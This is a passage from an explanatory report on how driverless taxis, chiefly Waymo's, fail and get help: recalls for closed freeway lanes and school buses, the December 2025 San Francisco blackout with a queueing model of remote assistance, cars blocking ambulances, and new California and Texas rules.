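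A remote agent who joined at that moment would see the same lorry and the same apparently clear junction. To answer correctly, the agent would need a recording of the previous few seconds showing the officer's raised hand. None of the published accounts covers whether the car contacted an agent on 8 May, whether the crash hurt anyone, or which city it happened in.

Police had complained of similar behaviour. San Francisco's Deputy Chief Jones told the Police Executive Research Forum that robotaxis "have tremendous trouble dealing with human traffic control", and described a Waymo that stopped for motorcycle officers at an intersection and then drove around them. He added that an officer can't talk to anyone through the outside of the car. When a human driver misunderstands a gesture, the officer usually alerts them within seconds by shouting.

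Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, nearly six months after the crash. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the update is meant to improve how the cars respond to commands from police and other emergency staff at intersections. Waymo hasn't published a measurement of how well the update works when something blocks the car's view of the officer.

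### What a recall repairs

Mistakes like these account for few of Waymo's serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 72 of them, another road user ran into the Waymo, 48 times from behind. When Waymo's cars did make a mistake, they were almost always too cautious. The review relied on Waymo's own crash reports and ended before the first closed-lane entries.

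Waymo describes recalls as "standard steps" in validating and refining its technology, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The company has a point, since in June it changed the software of 3,871 cars in two weeks, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

Each recall, however, covers one kind of scene. One in 2025 covered 1,212 cars that could hit chains, gates and similar barriers, and followed an NHTSA investigation of 16 reports of such collisions (CBS News, *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers*). Another, in May 2026, concerned flooded roads. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected water they might be unable to cross, but slowed down instead of stopping.

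This is the "drive/fail/fix" process that Koopman described, and the closed lanes reveal a further weakness in it. He worried about kinds of event that a developer has never seen, but Waymo had already seen this one. By June, it had seen 13 cars enter freeway closures, had studied the causes and had written software to fix the problem. Cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. Closed freeway lanes evidently differ in their cones, signs, gaps, lighting and surrounding traffic, so a fix that works on the recorded scenes may not work on others. The same uncertainty applies to a simulation that Uber ran after the Tempe crash, in which its revised software braked for Herzberg in time, because the test shows only that the software can now handle that scene.

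Restricting the ODD is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't depend on recognising the next odd scene. A driverless car that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, even if it would misread the cones. Waymo took a similar approach to floods, tightening weather limits and changing the cars' maps as an interim remedy. A partial restriction is weaker because someone has to predict where the dangerous scenes will occur, and the limits of 6 November evidently missed some.

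Without freeways, the service is less useful because many trips in California take longer and may cost more, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out. The cars also still encounter roadworks and officers on city streets. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a final fix for closed lanes, and its driverless cars remained off the freeways.

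## Incident reports: the car asked and the help was late or wrong

A car that detects its own uncertainty, stops and requests help avoids the mistakes made in Tempe and on the closed freeways, but it then depends on a prompt and correct answer. In San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at dark traffic signals that the remote agents fell behind. In Austin about three weeks later, an agent gave a car a wrong answer about a school bus, and the car acted on it.

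### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Most of the timings come from two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) followed two weeks later, on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

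| Time | Event | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From noon | Traffic signals start to go dark | Waymo |
| 2:20 PM | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:28 PM | City staff ask Waymo to move a disabled car that has stopped an ambulance | SFMTA |
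| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 PM | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. According to Waymo, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the rule of treating them as four-way stops usually worked.

The same cars also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which is nearly two per car and at least 53 hours in total. The commission counts such a stop when a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo at first claimed the number was confidential, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded the company for withholding it.

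More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA) in its summary of a March 2026 public hearing. (The summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops.) Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as a congested merge, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. But the total also doesn't show how long the stops lasted beyond two minutes, and at the hearing Waymo declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

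The two filings differ on the early afternoon. Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but the city's log lists one blocking a fire crew at 2:20 PM. One car isn't enough to show that the fleet was already having trouble, and the log doesn't show whether that car was waiting for an answer.

The city identified 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes its staff were too busy to record many others. Incidents peaked after Waymo had suspended rides, probably because each car still had to find a place to park or return to a depot, and might pass through more dark junctions on the way.

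### The backlog and the mobile networks

Two days after the blackout, Waymo had still not explained why its cars stayed put for so long, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In the meantime, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith offered some possible explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he called speculation. The power cut might have disabled all wireless communication, leaving the cars unable to receive help. Or the cars may have rejected everything the remote agents suggested. Waymo might also have managed its queue of requests badly, making delays longer than a shortage of agents alone would cause.

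Waymo then confirmed the backlog, saying that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests had delayed the replies. It had introduced these requests out of caution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

Neither Waymo's public explanation nor its filing mentions a mobile network failure. A complete loss of communication would also be hard to reconcile with a surge of requests, which travel over the same networks. Weak connections in some districts could still have lengthened individual sessions, but that is conjecture, as is the idea that the cars rejected advice.

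The filing establishes that a car that has asked for this kind of confirmation waits until an agent responds. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey described cars that keep driving while they wait, so dark signals seem to have been an exception. Smith says SAE Level 3 is arguably a better description than Level 4 if a car waiting for help pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not.

### How a queue gets out of hand

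Such a backlog can form quickly. Suppose a company has 70 agents, roughly Waymo's normal staffing in early 2026, and each request takes 30 seconds. Together the agents can handle 140 requests a minute. If the company has 3,000 cars and each sends one request an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and the agents are busy 36% of the time.

Chance alone would almost never overload them. If the cars ask for help independently, the number of requests in a minute has a standard deviation of about 7, so it rarely falls outside 36 to 64. A minute with more than 140 requests would be nearly 13 standard deviations above the average.

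Now suppose the power fails in one city and 1,000 of the cars each start asking for help every three minutes. They send 333 requests a minute and the other 2,000 cars still send 33, so about 367 requests arrive each minute while the agents answer 140. The queue grows by 227 cars in the first minute.

The growth slows down because a waiting car doesn't send new requests. If a car in the blackout drives for three minutes after each answer and then waits W minutes for the next, it sends one request every 3 + W minutes. The cars elsewhere send one every 60 + W minutes. The queue stops growing when requests arrive only as fast as the agents can answer them:

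1,000/(3 + W) + 2,000/(60 + W) = 140

The calculated wait is about 6.1 minutes, including the 30 seconds with an agent. At any moment, about 670 of the 1,000 cars in the blackout are standing still. If the agents answer requests in the order they arrive, cars in cities with working signals also wait about six minutes.

At this point, small changes in the agents' speed greatly affect the wait. If agents need a minute instead of 30 seconds to understand a chaotic junction, and every other request also takes twice as long, the wait more than triples to about 19 minutes, and about 865 of the 1,000 cars are standing still.

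A company that plans its staffing from average demand would not anticipate the surge in requests from a blackout like this. One six-hour blackout of this size each year would add at most about 114,000 requests, raising the yearly average from 50 requests a minute to only 50.2. To answer every request promptly during the blackout, the company would need about 184 agents on duty, who would be busy only 14% of the time on an ordinary day.

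Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than adding agents. If the cars in the blackout asked for help every 15 minutes instead of every three, the total would be 100 requests a minute, which the original 70 agents could handle.

The example does not account for stopped cars blocking one another, which Smith noticed robotaxis doing in the pictures from San Francisco. Answering the third car in a line does not help while the first is still waiting, so an agent who takes requests in order of arrival may not get any cars moving. A better system would start with the car that blocks the most traffic, and Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a form of triage for operational problems. Nobody outside the company can compare the example with the real evening, because Waymo has not published the number of requests, the response times or the number of agents on duty.

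### Fifty-three minutes on the phone

The city could also call a hotline that Waymo runs for emergency services. Between about 3 PM and 8 PM, dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the phone for 53 minutes. The ambulance held up by a disabled Waymo arrived 40 minutes late.

At 5:46 PM Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes five such texts in three hours. At 8:24 PM Mawakana replied that all the locations were clear and apologised that her teams had not told him sooner.

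Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests. But an emergency line is of little use if it fails whenever the ordinary queue does. The surge also can't be the whole explanation, because dispatchers called the hotline five times during an emergency on 8 June 2025, for a total of 38 minutes, without an effective response. The city says that Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

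### More agents, earlier suspension or fewer questions

Koopman told Fortune that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. That would have been about 55 minutes sooner on Waymo's timeline and might have been more than three and a half hours sooner on the city's, though Waymo could easily have dismissed one blocked fire crew as an isolated problem.

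His distinction between management and software is useful, but the two are hard to separate here. The developer decides how uncertain a car must be before it asks for help, and whether it may stop waiting for an answer. Those settings produced the demand that the agents could not meet.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and thought the cars could have avoided the jams if the company had let them cross without the extra check. The 7,000 successful crossings give this some support, but Waymo has not published how many of those cars requested a check first or how often agents told a car to wait. If agents nearly always approved, the checks added delay and little safety, but if they often refused, cars without the checks would have entered some junctions at the wrong moment.

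According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup capacity for catastrophic failures. Cummings directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road safety regulator. In the invented example, the company would have to find 114 more trained agents within minutes. A reserve shared between companies might supply them at a tolerable cost, since blackouts rarely hit several cities at once, but the agents would need to know each company's system.

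Extra agents would be little help if an earthquake brought down the mobile networks. Koopman asked what would have happened in San Francisco if the cause had been an earthquake, and wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle one. He and Cummings favour additional permits for large fleets. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to test those plans in joint exercises with city agencies.

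Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly rise, which would allow the company to act sooner. Its staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

Marking a region where many signals are dead can reduce requests for help without making the cars less cautious. In a made-up example, a camera image shows a signal with no lit lamp, which is 10,000 times as likely if the signal is dead as if it is working. If one signal in 1,000 is dead on an ordinary day, the odds that this one is dead are about 10 to 1, or 91%. A car that needs 99.9% confidence would ask for help. In a marked region where half the signals are dead, the same image gives odds of 10,000 to 1, or 99.99%, so the car can proceed under the four-way-stop rule.

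The marking also makes cars in the marked region more likely to mistake a powered signal for a dead one when glare or a lorry hides its lamp. It does not help them judge whether other drivers will stop. And because it only addresses blackouts, another kind of event that confuses many cars at once could produce the same queue.

### Other stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the city of Wuhan, some of them in the middle of fast roads. Police blamed a "system malfunction". The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes a passenger whose screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone.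 Others were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some people stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

A commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers. On this account, the loss triggered a "minimal risk" strategy that stopped the cars where they were, and several vehicles then rear-ended others. Police reported no injuries and have not publicly confirmed the cause. If the account is right, Wuhan suffered roughly the failure that Smith had imagined for San Francisco, and more agents would not have helped. The same article reports that service in Wuhan was still suspended in July and that a draft compulsory national standard would require cars to handle a failure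 of communication or remote assistance by themselves.

Field staff are even harder to provide quickly than remote agents. If ten crews each need 20 minutes to reach and move a car, 100 cars will take them three hours and 20 minutes.

Smaller events also trapped cars in American cities. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes Waymos stuck in holiday traffic. In November 2026, several Waymos blocked flooded junctions in San Francisco, and one stopped in the middle of a road and told its passenger to stay inside, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo paused the service until the weather improved, a response like the one Koopman had recommended after the blackout. It is unclear whether any of these cars were waiting for an agent.

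### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 AM on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. State law requires drivers to stop for these signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes what followed.

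An empty Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote agents the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

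Five human drivers made the same mistake at the same bus without a remote agent to mislead them. But the Waymo had already stopped correctly, and it would have obeyed the law if it had stayed still and not asked for help. In most of the failures described so far, a person might have corrected the software's mistake, but here the remote agent's answer undid a correct decision.

The form of the question doesn't obviously explain the agent's error. The car asked about a visible fact, whereas asking the agent to approve a plan to drive on would have invited automation bias. An agent who seldom saw a bus with active signals might have been more likely to miss one because of the low-prevalence effect, but nothing published about the case confirms this.

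### Why the car may have accepted "No"

Waymo says that its cars can reject an agent's advice, but this car didn't. The company has not published what the software calculated. The car may have accepted the advice because the lane past the bus was clear, so a check for collisions would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might step out, which is why the law requires traffic to wait.

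A car that rejects answers to its own questions also has a problem, because it asks when it is unsure and so has only weak evidence for overruling the reply. As an invented example, suppose the car puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the agent says "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to about 4.5%, so the car has good reason to believe the agent is right.

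The car should still wait. With the same penalties as before, 1,000 for an error and 1 for waiting, Chow's rule allows it to move only if the chance of error is at most 0.1%, and here the chance is 4.5%. The penalty for waiting is small because a bus picking up students soon leaves.

The car could also ask another agent. If the two agents' mistakes were unrelated, a second "No" would reduce the chance to just under 0.1%, which is barely enough. In practice, both agents would see the same images and might misread them in the same way, so a second "No" would reduce the chance by less. A developer could instead have the car hold immediately after a "Yes" but move after a "No" only if its own sensors no longer detected flashing lights or an extended arm.

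The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", how long the agent looked, which images were on the screen, or whether the car compared the answer with its own reading of the lights and arms. The board is also investigating a similar incident that happened two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

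### A recall for a different mistake

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses a month before the incident in Austin. The problem had become public after an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

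The recall papers describe a fault that didn't involve a remote agent. Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up "priority vehicles" such as buses. After a car stopped for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and move it out of the way, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The software had recognised the bus, but the rule against holding up buses wrongly overrode the rule to stop for school buses.

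Waymo finished installing a correction by 17 November and filed recall 25E-084 on 10 December. The NTSB says the recall covered 3,067 vehicles, while NHTSA has since used the figure 2,895. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had brought performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

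Austin's school district was not convinced. By 1 December it had recorded a 20th violation since the start of the school year, and it told CBS that this one came after the update. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reports that the district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while students were travelling to and from school, and that Waymo refused. In the morning, the request covered 5:20 to 9:30, which includes the time of the incident on East Oltorf Street.

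Koopman contradicts Peña's comparison with human drivers. He mentions a rough calculation that makes Waymo perhaps ten times worse than people at this task, but he doesn't show it. A proper comparison would need to account for how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and neither man gives those numbers.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the December recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA knows of happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026.

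Both statements can be true. The faulty software was in use for about three months, from 20 August 2025, whereas nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Even if the update had halved the monthly number of incidents, about twice as many would have happened after it as before. NHTSA's count shows that the violations continued, but the update may still have made them less frequent.

The absence of citations is encouraging, since schools were open for much of the period from March to November, but a car can be cited only if someone detects the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses have cameras that record violations automatically, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching. Incidents in cities without such cameras may be recorded only in Waymo's own logs.

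Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to identify the causes of the later incidents. If some of them began with a wrong answer from an agent, as the 12 January incident did, an update that only stopped the car from making way for the bus could not have prevented them. Waymo would also have to change how its agents answer, or how much evidence the car requires before it drives on after an agent's "No".

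## Incident reports: the car stopped and the stop did harm

Staying stopped is usually sensible when a self-driving car can't interpret a situation, and it would have been the right response to the school bus in Austin. The safety case for driverless taxis depends heavily on cars doing this. But a stopped car takes up road space that someone else may urgently need.

### Why designers trust a stop

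Stopping removes a car's kinetic energy, which rises with the square of its speed and is nine times as great at 30 mph as at 10 mph. Stopping also gives a remote worker time to study the scene. If bad weather has degraded a sensor or a part has failed, Tandon and colleagues agree that the car should stop as soon as possible and wait.

They add that this reasoning assumes the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. A moving vehicle that hits the stopped one adds its own energy to the crash. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier study by some of them that simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on a city street and braking in a straight line, with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that such a stop can be unsafe.

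A rough calculation shows why. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 mph, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 20 metres to avoid hitting it. If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², about 6 metres is enough.

Brettin and colleagues therefore hold that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up stationary and unharmed. J3016 similarly distinguishes "failure mitigation", such as stopping in the lane, from reaching a minimal risk condition.

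### An ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A Waymo on its way to pick up a nearby passenger stopped partway through a U-turn, sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs the next two minutes from a bystander's video. A woman pleads with the car to go. About 30 seconds in, a police officer arrives and scans a QR code on the car's side to reach Waymo's staff. He needs about 30 seconds to get in, and nearly a minute more to turn off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage. According to Waymo, the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

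Waymo said the car had immediately begun the U-turn to clear the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. If so, the car had detected that it needed to move but started a manoeuvre it couldn't finish. The video shows it inching forward without getting out of the way. Koopman told Axios that people have an "amazing ability to muddle through" novel and uncertain situations, where machine learning is at its worst.

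The harm was probably small. Robert Luckritz, head of the local emergency medical service, said that crews were on the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the incident had affected any patient. Since the blockage lasted longer than that, other crews had presumably got through first. Axios reports that the blocked ambulance looked for another route, while a spokesperson for the service said the officer moved the car so that its units could proceed. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* notes that some commenters on the video also blamed human drivers in the other lane for leaving no room.

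A few minutes can still matter a great deal in the next emergency. In the earlier invented example, a second of waiting counted as a loss of at most 3, and a serious driving error as 1,000. Suppose a second counts as 10 when an ambulance is waiting. A three-minute stop then counts as 1,800, more than the error it was meant to prevent. To weigh the stop correctly, the car's software has to detect the ambulance and recognize that the car is blocking it.

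### Thirty minutes on Interstate 280

In August 2025, police near Redwood City, south of San Francisco, were turning traffic round on Interstate 280 because of a grass fire. A Waymo carrying a passenger got stuck trying to get past stopped cars, and Waymo's remote staff couldn't free it. An employee then asked for officers at the scene to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*.

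Senator Dave Cortese's office says in *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* that a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it. More agents or faster replies would not have helped, because Waymo's staff were already dealing with the car and still couldn't move it.

By March 2026, TechCrunch had found at least six cases, including this one, where police officers or firefighters took control of a Waymo during an emergency and moved it out of traffic. Waymo has its own roadside assistance team, but responders can't always wait for it.

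### San Francisco's complaints in 2023

San Francisco had reported similar problems when the fleets were much smaller. Fortune reports that the city's transport and fire officials flagged dozens of standstills in the months before August 2023, when state regulators let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid services. The Hustle's *Where there’s smoke, there’s an autonomous vehicle blocking a fire* counts 55 incidents. In one, a robotaxi forced a fire engine to back up and take another route. About a week after the decision, a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and regulators halved Cruise's active fleet while they investigated.

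That summer, about ten robotaxis also stopped at the same time in the city's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets.

In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation dated 7 August 2023, the City and County of San Francisco asked how such incidents ended and how long they took. The possible helpers included a remote adviser, customer service, the company's field crew and the police. The city argued that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation at the scene were much faster than any of the companies' substitutes. It could not say how long the stops lasted because Cruise did not disclose this.

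### Eleven entries and no rate

Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of such incidents in a table with 11 entries. They labelled each entry by the part of the driving system that seemed to need improvement, and gave seven entries two labels.

| Label | Entries | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | 5 | Cars drove through emergency scenes and into downed wires |
| Planning | 6 | Cars that pulled over in severe weather in Austin partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp |
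| Control | 7 | About ten robotaxis stopped together in North Beach |

The labels help to sort remedies, but they are partly guesses because outsiders rarely see a car's logs. "Control" is also broader here than in the usual description of an automated driving system (ADS), since Tandon and colleagues discuss remote assistance and remote driving under that heading.

The entries are too different to count as equal cases. One covers a single car that police stopped for driving at night without headlights, another covers repeated complaints from San Francisco's transport agency, and a third covers a delivery robot. The list also includes the Cruise collision, in which the car did further harm by moving off again. Seven "control" entries and five "perception" entries therefore don't show that control fails more often.

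Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many such situations the cars encountered, as with the closed freeway lanes. Here the count of failures is also incomplete, because a bystander is much more likely to film a car in front of an ambulance than one on an empty street at night.

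Suppose a fleet encounters emergency vehicles 10,000 times in a year and the press reports six obstructions. The failure rate is 0.06% if the press found every case, but 0.6% if it found one in ten. Human drivers also block ambulances, so a fair comparison would need the same figures for them.

### "Default roadside assistance"

The day after the shooting in Austin, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors held its hearing on the December blackout. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police officers and other responders were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to Futurism. She called this untenable. Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had trained 1,000 of the city's responders online. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood replied that Waymo still seemed to expect responders to do the work and was only offering to train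 them better.

Waymo told SFGate that first responders had asked to be able to disengage the ADS and move a car. The company said it was not trying to make this the default and preferred that the car leave the traffic lane by itself when it could. Waymo also says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person.

The figures from the blackout only partly support Carroll's complaint. SFCTA reports that responders directly handled at least two of the 63 or more manual retrievals, or about 3%. Carroll counted at least four intersections where police had to help, but her count included calls to the company or a tow truck. The two sides agreed at the hearing that companies rely too much on responders to remove disabled cars.

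The manual override is valuable. The officer in Austin cleared the road within about two minutes of arriving, and few field crews could have reached the car that fast. But when a police officer moves the car, the company saves the expense of sending its own crew. If the override works well, the company has less reason to station crews nearby, unless someone charges it for the officer's time or requires it to provide crews.

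### What governments now require

Governments have responded with a mixture of demands and binding rules.

| Measure | What it requires | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA's letter to developers | Meetings about interference with first responders | Sent 8 July 2026, with no penalties specified |
| Texas rules | Licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight | Announced by June 2026 |
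| California's AB 1777 | A voice link to company staff, and prompt departure from emergency areas | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| California's SB 1246 | Local technicians, US-based remote drivers, and penalties for long obstructions | Signed into law in September 2026, in force from 1 July 2028 |

NHTSA (2026) reported a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to handle emergency scenes a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". A fleet that drives millions of miles a week will meet sirens and flares, so its developer can't treat them as unexpected. But the layout of a particular scene may still be new to the software, as with the closed freeway lanes.

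Morrison asked developers to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* notes that the letter specified no penalties, but NHTSA said it would use its enforcement powers against developers that left serious problems unsolved. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency was also starting work on national performance standards and on its first major guidance for developers since 2017.

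On 14 September, an empty Waymo in Austin got into a slow standoff with a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway. AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck* reports that a human supervisor had to intervene. The problem had not gone away by then, but one case can't show whether the letter had any effect.

Texas introduced new regulations after robotaxis blocked emergency responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). An emergency response plan could help a dispatcher reach the right person at the company, but it is less likely to help an officer who finds a car blocking the road, unless the plan also includes a way to get the car moving.

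California's rules are more specific. Asperin (2026) explains in *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* that AB 1777 lets police issue citations to the manufacturer of a driverless car. Companies must give responders a two-way voice link to company staff, and their cars must leave an area within two minutes of emergency officials marking it off electronically. This limit should keep cars that can still drive away from a fire, but a car that can't move won't be able to comply. The law sets no fixed punishment. An analysis for the California Legislature also describes wider reporting of system failures and immobilised vehicles, apparently under rules from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

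Senator Cortese's SB 1246 became law on 30 September (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026). In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, Conklin (2026) writes that until the law takes effect, companies have no duty to send anyone to the scene when a car crashes or blocks the road. Conklin lobbies for California's cities, which supported the bill.

From July 2028, robotaxi companies in California will have to provide local incident technicians. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reports that companies can be fined when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency. The maximum fine is $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Companies will also have to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure, and responders will be able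 to have a car disabled.

The 30-minute threshold leaves out much of the harm. The blockage in Austin lasted less than three minutes. The officer on Interstate 280 needed about 30 minutes, so that case might or might not have qualified. If a police officer moves the car after ten minutes, the obstruction presumably ends and the company pays nothing, even though San Francisco's officials complain about this kind of rescue.

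Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. The June text described in the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) set limits of 5 and 30 minutes for clearing an obstruction. The bill had also required one remote worker for every three cars, and technicians who could respond within 10 minutes. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called these requirements arbitrary, because a fixed ratio doesn't account for how often cars request help.

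The objection to the ratio seems right. The ratio would have required 1,000 people on duty for 3,000 cars, when Waymo had about 70. In the hypothetical blackout, 184 agents were enough for a fleet of that size. No number of agents could have moved the car on Interstate 280. The ratio does not appear in the list of provisions that Cortese's office published when the bill went to the governor.

An earlier version of the location rule would have required remote assistants and remote drivers to work in the United States, but the final version covers only remote drivers. An analysis for the California State Assembly defines the two jobs separately, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines may fall outside the rule if they only give advice. Senator Markey wants federal oversight of remote staff, which could apply the same standard in every state.

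### Better places to stop

A car can do less harm by choosing where it stops. The cars that pulled over in bad weather in Austin were following a reasonable safety plan, but some partly blocked traffic. Tandon and colleagues recommend that cars choose stopping places clear of lanes and ramps.

The added risk is that an uncertain car has to keep driving until it reaches such a place. At 10 mph, driving 100 metres takes about 22 seconds. Suppose the car expects to wait three minutes for help in a lane where each second counts as a loss of 0.3, for a total loss of 54. If a serious error on the way counts as a loss of 1,000, moving is better if the chance of one is below 5.4%. After a collision, the car should stay still because someone may be underneath it, as someone was in the Cruise case.

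A car can use maps to find places to stop, but maps go out of date. Tandon and colleagues note that digital records of kerb rules are incomplete and typically updated only once a quarter. A bay that is free on the map may contain a builder's skip, so the car still has to check the space with its sensors.

### Directions from people at the scene

The officer in Austin could have waved the car into the garage if it had been able to follow spoken or signalled directions. Police in four cities told the Police Executive Research Forum that driverless cars struggle with irregular street closures and don't always respond properly when officers direct traffic. A car that could follow directions would also be less likely to make the opposite mistake of driving on when it shouldn't, as one Waymo did when it tried to pass the police cars in a freeway traffic break.

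Researchers have built models that turn an instruction such as "pull over at the curb" into a planned path. According to Tandon and colleagues, these researchers tested the models in simulated or constrained settings and largely assumed that every instruction was valid and clear. On a real street, two people may shout different instructions. The woman in the Austin video was telling the car to go, but she couldn't know whether its path was clear.

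Anyone can put on a yellow vest and wave, so if a car accepts weak proof of authority, strangers can direct it into danger or trap its passenger. Requiring stronger proof would make the car ignore some real officers. Similarly, faster access to the manual override would have saved time in Austin, but it could also make the car easier to steal. Verified officers could perhaps have a digital key, though distributing it to every police force and fire department would take some time.

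### Remote driving at low speed

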